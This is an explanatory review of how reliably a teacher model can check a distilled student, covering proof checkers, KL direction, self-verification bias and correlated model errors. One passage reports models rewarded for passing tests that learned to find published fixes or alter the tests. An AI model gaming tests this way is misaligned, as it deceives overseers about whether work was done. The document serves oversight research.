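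OpenAI audited only the problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Flawed tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, though the problems OpenAI did not audit may also have flaws. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but a later OpenAI audit found that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, according to the news site NeuronFeed.

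These flaws mostly make a check too strict. A teacher using such a check would reject some of its student's correct answers, which is a different problem from accepting copied errors. OpenAI also found that all the frontier models it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems, so they had seen those problems in training. A model that remembers the developers' fix can pass a test that no other correct solution would pass.

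### Formal proof

A formal proof is the strictest kind of outside evidence. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a logic. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) has a language model write proofs that software is correct and checks each one with the proof assistant Coq. If Coq rejects a proof, the model receives the failing step and the error message and tries again. The system also bans the commands `admit` and `Admitted`, which let an author leave part of a proof unfinished, and checks that the proof covers every lemma. Without these rules, Coq could accept an incomplete proof.

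If somebody else wrote the statement to be proved, a proof checker such as Coq will reject a false step that the student copied from the teacher, even if the teacher always makes the same mistake. A teacher might approve an invalid proof that uses the false rule about products and factors, but Coq would reject that proof because the rule has not been proved.

A proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong. A program that sorts a list should return the same items in order. If the specification requires only that the result be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof assistant will confirm this. In the example with hours and minutes, a teacher could likewise write a specification that requires all three units and then prove that the student's program meets it.

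Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how often this matters. They gathered 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, of which 903 were wrong. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each received a program with its task description and wrote a formal specification, without being told whether the program was correct. The tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. With a good specification, this proof fails for a wrong program, but some wrong programs passed because the specification was too weak to expose the fault or described what the program did instead of what the task required.

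More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem, even when the model first had to work out the expected result from the task description alone. A rival method that reasons about the program in ordinary language, without proving anything, was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted a program as wrong whenever Frama-C failed to verify it, which penalises the formal method when the model cannot complete a proof for a correct program. However, even a valid proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may not fully capture the requirement.

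### A second model as outside evidence

Another language model can also provide evidence from outside the teacher, but this evidence is much weaker than a proof or a test run because the second model may make the same mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested how much a second model adds. (*Mind the Gap* has a different Song as its first author.) The test used 30 documents in Korean by Claude Opus 4.6, made up of ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Reviewers listed the faults they found in a document, and a program matched their lists to the planted errors.

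Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 of the 150 errors between them (42.7%). One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). Both models found 35 of those 85 errors, and neither found the remaining 65 of the 150.

This looks like good evidence for an outside reviewer, but Song gives several reasons for caution:

- GPT-5.4 may just be the better reviewer. It found 64 errors in a single review, against 56 for Opus 4.6. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference of 4.1 points was not statistically significant.
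- The records of the reviews by Opus 4.6 are copies with no original output to compare them with. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.
- Nobody checked the matching program by hand. It looks for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have missed errors that Opus 4.6 did find.
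- The main comparison is among the most favourable of the possible ones. In other runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews between 30.0% and 42.7%.

On code, Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work better than GPT-5.4 did. Song measured this with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported faults that match a planted error. Opus 4.6 scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%, or 29.8% when it had the same information as Opus 4.6. Song did not test these differences for significance. Opus 4.6 planted the errors in separate sessions, so they are not mistakes it made when it was trying to be correct. The experiment is much more informative about how much two reviewers overlap than about whether a teacher's own errors are especially hard for it to see.

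### Every check stands in for what somebody wanted

The broadest objection to the third view comes from the Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team argues that every test or judge is only a proxy for whether a program does what its user wanted. Users leave much unsaid and often don't notice an omission until they see a program that gets it wrong. The team also thinks the old idea that checking is easier than solving is becoming false for coding agents, since models can write complicated programs that are hard to verify.

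The team wants a check to be practical at scale, faithful to what the user wanted, and robust against exploitation, but thinks existing checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests are practical at scale and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wanted. Model judges are practical at scale and more faithful but easier to exploit. Human experts are faithful and robust but too expensive to use on everything.

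Checking against outside evidence still requires judgement, because somebody has to decide whether the tests fit the task. The Qwen team built a model judge for this that could inspect files and run commands, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. It identified clear task descriptions well, with an F1 of 91% to 95%. Its F1 was only 75% to 81% on whether the tests matched the description, which a teacher also has to decide before trusting a set of tests.

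Training makes the mismatch worse. When a developer rewards a model for passing tests, the model may learn to pass them without solving the problem, for example by finding the published fix online or altering the tests. The team reports that 28.6% of attempts on three sets of software problems succeeded this way before it began filtering the tasks and monitoring the model's behaviour. Afterwards, only 0.6% did, and the share of honest solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. A student trained on test results could learn the same tricks.

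The audit of SWE-bench Verified supports the objection that outside checks are imperfect. For copied errors, however, whether a check shares the teacher's mistakes matters more than whether it is perfect. The Qwen team found tests that required a spelling mistake from the original code. Such a test will reject a correct program, but it does not favour the teacher's errors over anyone else's. The teacher's own tests for the function with hours and minutes contained no spelling mistakes, but they accepted the copied error every time.

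## Which of the teacher's mistakes reach the student

A teacher's check protects less when the student copies the teacher's mistakes. How much less depends on which mistakes the student picks up and how often the teacher makes them. Distillation passes on some mistakes much faster than others, depending partly on the training method and on whether the student already makes the mistake occasionally.

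### Forward and reverse KL

On-policy distillation compares the teacher's and student's probabilities at every token the student writes, usually using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a weighted average, over all possible next tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Forward KL weights the average by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL by the student's. Both are zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so with enough training either could teach the student all of the teacher's mistakes.

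Forward and reverse KL differ in how quickly they pass the teacher's mistakes to the student. If the teacher often makes a mistake that the student almost never makes, forward KL pushes the student strongly towards it. Reverse KL hardly pushes the student towards it at all, because in its common form the teacher grades only the tokens the student has written, and the student almost never writes the mistaken token.

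For a choice between a right token and a wrong one, let *p* be the student's probability of the wrong token and *q* the teacher's. Training changes the student's log-odds of making the mistake, which are ln(p / (1 − p)). Li and colleagues give the push on these log-odds under reverse KL, for a learning rate of 1, as

push = 2 × p × (1 − p) × [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))]

The factor *p* makes the push tiny when the student rarely makes the mistake. Under forward KL, the push is just 2 × (q − p). The table compares the two pushes for a teacher that makes the mistake 20% of the time.

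| Student's starting rate | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.399 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.380 | 0.064 |
| 3% | 0.340 | 0.122 |
| 10% | 0.200 | 0.146 |

At the lowest starting rate, forward KL pushes almost 50 times as hard. The formula treats each choice separately, but in a real model the same parameters affect many choices. Li and colleagues found that the formula correctly predicted which method copies an error and the student's final rate, but not how long the copying takes.

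### A list that ends one item early

Li and colleagues tested the effect of direction by giving their teachers a known fault. The task was to read eight items, such as products matching a shopping query, and return a JSON list with an ID and a score for each. They fine-tuned the teachers on lists, about a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then ended the list early on 19% to 22% of samples. Before distillation, the students did so on at most one sample in 808.

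Each student then went through on-policy distillation with forward KL and, separately, with reverse KL, using the same starting point, prompts and learning rate. The table shows how much the share of lists closed early had risen after 42 training steps, averaged over five runs. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Rise with forward KL (points) | Rise with reverse KL (points) |
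|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7 | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3 | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8 | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 2 | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4 | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3 7 | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

Reverse KL brought the students closer to their teachers, mostly in the scores they gave, but it barely changed the decision to close the list. Students fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the teacher's answers also copied the error, closing the list early on 19% to 23% of samples.

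The contrast held for other errors, including a repeated ID and two faults in database queries. It also held for teachers that closed the list early on between 2% and 78% of samples. When the teacher made this error on 78% of samples, forward KL raised the student's error rate from zero to 63% in 42 steps, and reverse KL left it at zero.

The decision to close the list accounted for about 0.1% of reverse KL's training signal on the Qwen3 student's answers, compared with 5% to 14% of forward KL's. Li and colleagues increased the reverse-KL signal at that decision to its size under forward KL and changed nothing else. The students then copied the error in every run, with both model pairs tested. This is strong evidence that reverse KL protected the students only because it put so little weight on a choice they rarely made.

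### When reverse KL copies errors too

Reverse KL delays the copying but does not prevent it. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen3 student five times longer, three of eight runs acquired the error and ended with error rates of 17% to 20%, about the same as the teacher's. The other five stayed at or below one error in 800 samples. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs also rose to about the teacher's rate. So a developer who finds no copied error after a short run can't assume that a longer run won't copy it.

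A teacher's mistake transfers quickly if the student already makes it occasionally. Li and colleagues prepared Qwen3 students that made a mistake at different rates, then trained them for 42 steps with reverse KL. The rate rose by 1 point in a student that started at 0.05%, by 11.7 points in one that started at 0.11%, and by 19.8 points in one that started at 1.3%. A starting rate of about 0.1% was therefore enough for fast transfer. For a larger Qwen3.5 student, the threshold was somewhere between 0.09% and 0.33%. Students probably often make natural mistakes at rates above such thresholds, because a teacher and student that learned from the same web pages may share a weak tendency towards the same wrong answer.

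A teacher can pass on its own error while correcting the student's. One student tended to run past the end of the list. Training it with reverse KL against the faulty teacher corrected this, but also taught it to close the list early, which it did on 9% of samples. Training against a teacher without the fault corrected the overrun just as well and caused almost no early closing.

Some developers also exaggerate the teacher's influence to push the student beyond what the teacher can do. In the student that started at 1.3%, this raised the rate of the copied error by 48 points, to more than twice the teacher's rate.

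A more ordinary mathematics task, trained with about 57 times the update budget of the list experiment, suggests that the delay may not last in practice. The student took up phrases typical of the teacher, even ones absent from its 1,024 starting samples, and closed a median of 97% of the gap in how often the two models used them. The comparison with the list error is loose because these were habits of wording rather than mistakes, and the student's answers had also become much longer.

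The delay applies to correct answers as well. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a student that had to carry out a chain of operations, recalling a number at each step. After training with reverse KL, the student followed the steps perfectly but got most of the numbers wrong, in one case writing 0135 for 8135. After training with forward KL and the same teacher, it got the numbers right. Reverse KL may therefore leave more of the student's own factual errors in place, even when the teacher knows the facts and could easily catch them. Forward KL removes more of those errors, but the student also picks up the teacher's errors more readily.

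Li and colleagues found no such trade-off in their list task. For every forward-KL student that made the error, they found a reverse-KL student that made it much less often and had about equal or better quality.

### Testing only the most likely output

Developers often test a model with greedy decoding, in which it always picks its most likely next token. This can hide occasional errors. If a teacher closes the list early 20% of the time, its greedy answer is still correct because it continues the list more often than not. After training with forward KL, the Qwen3 student closed the list early on about 13% of samples, yet 99.7% of its greedy outputs were valid. Greedy testing did show a drop in validity in the Llama and Olmo 3 students, so it can detect these errors, but not reliably.

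The same problem affects sorting a student's mistakes. An evaluator who looked only at the teacher's greedy answers would conclude that the teacher never closes lists early and wrongly count early closing as the student's own error. Li and colleagues recommend testing on sampled outputs, both to find which of the teacher's errors the student already makes and to check the student afterwards.

### Counting shared mistakes in particle classifiers

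The list experiment follows one planted error at a time. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* instead counts all the mistakes of one type that teacher and student share. Its small models classify whether a jet (a spray of particles) came from a top quark. Six teachers each taught five students with about 200,000 parameters. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities, weighted 0.7, and from the true labels.

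The mistakes are jets that a model wrongly accepts as top-quark jets when its threshold is set to accept half of the real ones. The table gives the counts for one student, a plain transformer, with the weakest and strongest teachers.

| Teacher | Student's training | Mistakes the teacher also makes | Mistakes the teacher does not make | Share of mistakes in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Without the teacher | 329 | 185 | 64% |
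| Weakest | Distilled | 372 | 87 | 81% |
| Strongest | Without the teacher | 211 | 303 | 41% |
| Strongest | Distilled | 235 | 100 | 70% |

Across all 30 pairs, the share of mistakes in common ranged from 41% to 70% without a teacher and from 61% to 86% after distillation.

Most of this increase comes from the mistakes that disappeared. Without learning from the strongest teacher, the student would still have shared 211 mistakes with it, presumably because some jets look like top-quark jets to any classifier. Distillation added only 24. But the added mistakes do come from the teacher. When one teacher wrongly accepted a jet and another rejected it, a student of the first teacher was more likely to accept it too. On the real top-quark jets that were hardest for the teacher, the student did better without a teacher, and distillation made it more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

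These counts also show how many mistakes the strongest teacher would catch if it checked its student by classifying every jet again. It would catch 303 of the student's 514 mistakes (59%) without distillation, and 100 of 335 (30%) after distillation. The number of mistakes it missed would rise slightly, from 211 to 235, even though the student makes fewer mistakes after distillation. The study did not test such a check, and these figures cover only wrongly accepted jets.

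A classifier of this kind always gives the same jet the same score, so it repeats any mistake it makes on that jet. Language models also make mistakes that appear on some attempts and not others.

### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

When the teacher lacks something altogether, comparing the student with the teacher can't reveal the error this causes. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove this for a simplified model with three small neural networks. The first represents the truth, the second is a teacher that resembles it but lacks one factor, and the third is a student trained to imitate the teacher. As the missing factor matters more, the student's distance from the truth grows, but its training and its distance from the teacher stay exactly the same. If the student imitates the teacher perfectly, its error equals the teacher's.

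The result assumes a teacher that cannot represent the missing factor. A language model may instead answer wrongly on most attempts and correctly on a few, and repeated sampling would reveal this inconsistency.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) offers a practical test for telling settled errors from occasional ones. The test takes a wrong greedy answer and draws 15 more samples at a fairly low temperature. If all 15 have the same meaning as the greedy answer, the error is called self-consistent, and otherwise inconsistent. These categories correspond closely to settled and occasional errors, but the test is strict. If a model gives the same wrong answer on 95% of samples, the chance that 15 in a row agree is only 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. The test would label more than half of such errors inconsistent, although a teacher that re-solved the question would almost always repeat them.

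The teachers in Li and colleagues' study made their planted errors on at most 78% of samples, so none of these errors was fully consistent, though the most frequent came closer.

### Re-solving and voting

Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the teacher gives the wrong one with probability *q*. If the teacher checks the student's answer by solving the question again once, it catches an error copied from the teacher with probability 1 − *q* and wrongly rejects a right answer with probability *q*.

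The teacher could instead solve the question five times and compare the student's answer with its most frequent one. This exposes a copied error if at least three of the five attempts are right, which has the probability

10 × (1 − q)³ × q² + 5 × (1 − q)⁴ × q + (1 − q)⁵

| Teacher's error rate, q | Copied errors caught, one attempt | Copied errors caught, majority of five | Right answers rejected, one attempt | Right answers rejected, majority of five |
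|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 94.2% | 20% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 5.8% | 80% | 94.2% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 95% | 99.9% |

Voting bases the verdict on the teacher's most common answer. This helps when the teacher is right more than half the time and hurts when it is right less than half the time. Solving the question once with greedy decoding has much the same effect as a very large vote. Greedy decoding hid the student's list error from a tester, but it would let the teacher catch the error because the teacher's greedy lists are complete.

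Whether the check helps also depends on how often the student makes the mistake. Forward KL left most of the students in the list experiment making the error about as often as their teachers, so this example gives both models the same error rate and treats their errors as independent. At a 20% error rate, the student is right 80% of the time, and 94% of the answers that survive one re-solving attempt are right, a verifier gain of 14 points. At 95%, the student is right 5% of the time, and only 0.3% of the surviving answers are right. The check makes things worse here because the teacher usually approves the shared mistake and rejects the rare correct answer.

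A student's copied errors will usually include occasional errors, which the teacher makes on some attempts, and settled ones, which it makes on almost every attempt. In the example with 1,000 answers, the student had 180 copied errors. Suppose the teacher makes 120 of these on 20% of its attempts and the other 60 on 95%. Re-solving each problem once then catches about 99 of the 180, and taking the majority of five attempts catches about 113. The majority vote misses about seven occasional errors and all 60 settled ones. More attempts could catch at most those seven, so nearly all the errors that remain after five attempts can't be caught by re-solving.

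The calculation makes two simplifications. First, teachers often make several different mistakes on the same question, and a teacher whose wrong answer differs from the student's will still reject the student's. Re-solving would therefore catch more copied errors than the table suggests, but a single attempt would reject just as many right answers. Second, it assumes that the teacher starts from the question alone. A teacher that reads the student's work before re-solving may repeat a mistake it would have avoided by itself, as often happened when the teacher in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* continued a student's wrong solution.

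These figures are calculations. Li and colleagues measured which errors students copy but did not test whether the teachers could catch them. Other researchers have measured re-solving on medical questions about images, and some have had teachers judge their own students.

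## Whether models accept their own mistakes more readily

A teacher model that only has to judge an answer doesn't need to re-solve the problem, and may notice an error while reading. Whether it does depends on how often it misjudges answers to the same questions it gets wrong itself. *Verification Mirage* measures this overlap for models that judge their own answers and each other's.

### Six models and their medical images

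The researchers gave six small vision-language models, which read images as well as text, questions about five sets of medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh session, judged whether the answer was right. The prompt did not identify the model that wrote the answer or include the correct answer.

The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers and rejected about 19% of their right ones. About 41% of all their answers were right, so about 45% of the accepted ones would be right, a verifier gain of about 3 points. Medical images seem to be a hard case, since five models that also judged their own answers about general images accepted 22 to 34 percentage points fewer of the wrong ones there.

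A high acceptance rate could mean that these models accept almost anything. To check, the researchers had all six models judge each of 20,394 wrong answers. They then estimated how much being the answer's author raised a model's odds of accepting it, controlling for each verifier's general leniency and for how convincing each model's mistakes were to all six. All six models were more likely to accept their own mistakes.

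| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own wrong answers | A 30% false acceptance rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 50% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 58% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 65% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 70% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 79% |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability. A verifier that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers has odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 2.32 gives odds of 0.99, a probability of about 50%, and multiplying by 8.53 gives 3.66, or about 79%. The same ratios add fewer points to a rate that is already high, so 71% would become 85% or 95%.

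These conversions apply to a single question. Average acceptance rates over many questions change less, because verifiers accept some wrong answers almost always and others almost never, whoever wrote them. A second experiment measured averages directly on 1,200 answers, half of them right. The models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers.

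Much of the effect is therefore a general preference for a model's own answers. The remaining 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0) are specific to mistakes and came mostly from Gemma, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT. The estimate for Phi-4 was in the opposite direction, though not reliably. The preference does less damage when it also covers right answers, because the verifier then accepts more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

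### Hiding the answer and looking at the image again

A model might accept its own mistake because seeing the proposed answer sways it. To test this, the researchers hid the answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a stricter rescoring of 1,503 wrong answers, the model made the same error again in 75.7% of cases, made a different or unclear error in 16.0%, and reached the right answer in 8.3%.

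When models checked answers by re-solving the problem, they accepted about 90% of the wrong ones, compared with 73% when asked for a plain verdict on the same datasets. So most of these mistakes behave like errors the models make consistently. The figures may overstate that consistency, because at least some of the re-solving used greedy decoding, which could make a model repeat a mistake every time even if it makes that mistake in only 60% of samples.

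Another explanation is that the models make little use of the image. When the researchers swapped each image for the most similar one in the same dataset, the verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the right answers they had accepted before. The swap changed many verdicts, so the models do use the image, but it overturned wrong acceptances only slightly more often than right ones.

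One test suggests that verifiers lack the specific information needed to settle the question, and that other information doesn't help. Verifiers were shown 40 images with a marked box and asked whether the box lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. Without extra information, 48% of attempts produced a correct verdict. Supplying the box's coordinate on the axis in question raised this to 57%, while supplying its coordinate on the other axis, which was true but irrelevant, gave 44%.

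### Turning an answer into one testable distinction

The researchers built a remedy called MirageCheck around this result. It re-examines only the answers that the verifier has already accepted, and uses the same model at every step, each time in a fresh session:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. This gives a rival answer.
2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what the image would have to show to tell them apart.
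3. In the Measure step, the model sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In the Bind step, the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports.
5. The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it.

Suppose the accepted answer is that a scan shows one lesion and the rival answer is that it shows two. The rival answer is used only to choose a neutral question, which here would ask the model to count the separate bright spots. If the model counts two without being told how the count will be used, its count matches the rival answer and the acceptance is withdrawn.

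Averaged over the six models, MirageCheck cut the false acceptance rate from 71.0% to 44.8%. The strongest competing method, which has the model describe the image before it sees the answer, had a rate of 59.4%. The paper's figures by dataset show a larger drop, from 72.9% to 39.5%, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

However, MirageCheck also rejects more right answers, about 36% instead of about 19%. If 41% of answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from about 45% to 50%, so the verifier gain is roughly 9 points instead of 3. The method also takes about nine requests per answer. Using nine requests for a majority vote of plain verdicts helped much less. On a sample from two datasets, the vote accepted 76.0% of wrong answers, compared with 55.8% for MirageCheck.

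It is less clear how MirageCheck works on settled errors. On one dataset, withdrawing acceptance whenever the model's new answer disagreed with the old one reduced false acceptance only from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck reduced it to 40.3%. Either MirageCheck's rival answers differed from the old answer more often than the re-solved ones did, or it withdrew many acceptances without a real disagreement. The researchers don't establish which. Withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random made the verifier worse, so the gain doesn't come from strictness alone.

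MirageCheck resembles checking a solution by substituting it back into the equation, because its verdict depends on a small observation that the original mistake does not necessarily affect. The method needs something to observe, though, and a teacher judging a short factual answer from memory has no image to measure. The neutral question would make the teacher recall the same stored fact.

### Similar models and similar mistakes

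A student is not its teacher, so the results on self-checking matter only if a verifier also goes easier on models that merely resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of resemblance called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It measures how much more often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions than their accuracy alone would lead one to expect:

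CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For one question, it is the sum over the options of *p₁* × *p₂*, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities that the models give the option. The measure averages this over all questions. Expected agreement assumes that the models are unrelated and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options:

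expected agreement = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × average of 1 / (n − 1)

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and *n* is the number of options. CAPA is 0 when the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and its maximum is 1.

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and that always put all their probability on one option, have an expected agreement of 65.3%. Suppose both are right on 70% of the questions and both are wrong on 10%. If they choose the same wrong option on 8% of the questions and different wrong options on 2%, they agree on 78% and CAPA is 0.37. If they always choose different wrong options, they agree on 70% and CAPA is 0.13. An older measure, which records only whether each model was right, gives 0.38 in both cases. The difference matters when a teacher checks a student by re-solving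 the question, because the teacher misses only the wrong answers that match its own.

Nine judge models marked written answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. Judges accepted a larger share of answers from models that were more similar to them on the CAPA similarity measure, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

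Models similar to an accurate judge also tend to be accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and the judge's scores fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. The scores count every accepted answer, right or wrong, so they show that judges favour similar models but not how much of that favour comes from accepting mistakes. Goel and colleagues also caution that the correlation does not establish a cause.

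They then compared 130 models, grouped by accuracy, using only pairs from different developers so that distillation within a company would not distort the result. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. An unrelated judge, the obvious alternative to a teacher, may therefore become less independent as models improve.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the same tendency more simply. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

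| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, by 2.2 points on Helm and 6.6 on HuggingFace after controlling for accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. Some pairs almost always agreed. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

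They also used models as judges that re-solve each question and mark by their own answers. Such a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate is the chance that it is also wrong multiplied by the chance that its wrong answer matches the student's. If a teacher also missed half of the questions its student got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it would accept 30% of the student's wrong answers. Copied errors are almost certain to match, so for them the rate is close to the chance that the teacher is also wrong.

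### Low overlap between verifiers

A study of long tasks seems to contradict these results. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models judge 2,458 items. Each item paired one requirement with a research report or the full record of a coding agent's actions, and the model decided whether the work met the requirement. People had already determined the correct verdicts. Three frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, had a balanced accuracy of 91% to 95% on the reports and 85% to 89% on the coding records. Yet the sets of items they misjudged overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding.

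The models also erred in different directions. On coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, Claude Opus 4.7 was the strictest. Peng and colleagues conclude that strong verifiers aren't interchangeable even when their scores are close.

The overlap is low but not negligible. The paper gives no formula for it, but it may be the number of errors two judges share divided by the number of errors either makes. If so, judges that each erred independently on 8% of items would overlap by about 4%, and judges that each erred on 13% would overlap by about 7%. The measured figures would then be three to four times what independence would give. When one judge was wrong, another was wrong about 28% of the time on reports and 34% on coding.

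The figures also answer a different question from those of Kim and colleagues. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia.

| What coincides | Example | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Two models' wrong answers | Both answer "Sydney" | Kim and colleagues; Goel and colleagues |
| Two verifiers' wrong verdicts | A third model answers "Sydney" and both accept it | Peng and colleagues |
| A model's wrong answer and a verifier's wrong verdict | One answers "Sydney" and the other accepts it | *Verification Mirage* |

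Low overlap between verdicts suggests that a second verifier would catch many of the first one's mistakes. It doesn't show that a verifier catches mistakes it would make when answering, because the judges in this study mostly read work by other models. The tasks differ too. Judges of long records err by missing details or adding requirements, and two models may do this in different places. Exam questions test knowledge that models have often learned from the same texts. Kim and colleagues also count only the questions that both models get wrong, which leaves out mistakes that only one model makes.

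Peng and colleagues also tested the effect of repeated verdicts from one verifier by asking GPT-OSS-120B for nine verdicts on each of a sample of coding items. The model was usually right on about 80% of the items, and voting raised its accuracy on those to close to 100%. On the other 20%, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five only 4.4%. Part of that drop is expected because the researchers sorted the items using the same nine verdicts. But the model's overall score was also 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

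### Repeated rounds of checking and repair

A teacher often checks its student's work more than once, sending back what it rejects and checking the new version. *Verification Mirage* tested five such rounds, using a new verifier session each time and giving the verdict and explanation to the model that answered. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval, while 1.5% to 5.9% became right. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck as the verifier, accuracy ended at 41.3%, so the remedy prevented the decline but brought almost no improvement.

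Checking in the same session as earlier repairs adds a different problem. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models judge step-by-step mathematical solutions. In one condition, the session already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a solution to another problem. In the control, it contained an equally long exchange on an unrelated task. The wording of the new request was the same in both conditions.

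After the repair exchange, all three models rejected fewer correct solutions under all five wordings of the request, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. They also caught fewer wrong solutions than with no earlier exchange, by 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. The models had become more lenient, with no detectable improvement in telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

Leniency was mostly helpful in this case. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 of one model's rejections of correct solutions and found that 41 had no defensible basis. But if half the solutions were correct, leniency would leave the share of accepted solutions that are correct at 89.9% for one model and lower it by about one percentage point for the other two.

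The effect was reversed in one of two Gemma models. The researchers had excluded that model because it barely responded to instructions to be strict or lenient. The solutions also came from an existing benchmark, so the study does not show whether repairs make a model more lenient specifically towards its own mistakes. A developer can avoid the problem by starting each check in a new session, but this does not address mistakes the verifier shares with the generator, as the five rounds on medical images show.

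### From self-checking to a teacher and its student

The odds ratios from self-checking don't apply to a student's own errors, but they suggest how well a teacher might still catch errors the student copied from it. The example with 1,000 answers assumes that the teacher accepts 30% of the student's own errors and 70% of copied ones, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4, within the measured range.

| Odds ratio for copied errors | Copied errors accepted, out of 180 | Accepted answers that are right |
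|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 54 | 88.1% |
| 2.32 | 90 | 84.1% |
| 5.4 (the original example) | 126 | 80.4% |
| 8.53 | 141 | 79.0% |

Even at the smallest measured ratio, 36 more copied errors would get through. The effect for a teacher may be smaller than the self-checking figures, though. The models in *Verification Mirage* were small, and Goel and colleagues found that resemblance influenced small judges more than large ones. Most of the wrong answers in *Verification Mirage* were ones that the models gave again when they re-solved the question. A student also copies its teacher's occasional errors, which the teacher may find easier to reject. The student may explain a copied error less well than its teacher would, which could make the mistake easier to spot.

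Other evidence suggests that the effect does not require identical models. Goel and colleagues found that models favour others similar to themselves across the whole range of similarity, consistent with Lu and colleagues' findings on similar solutions. Distillation makes a student more similar to its teacher.

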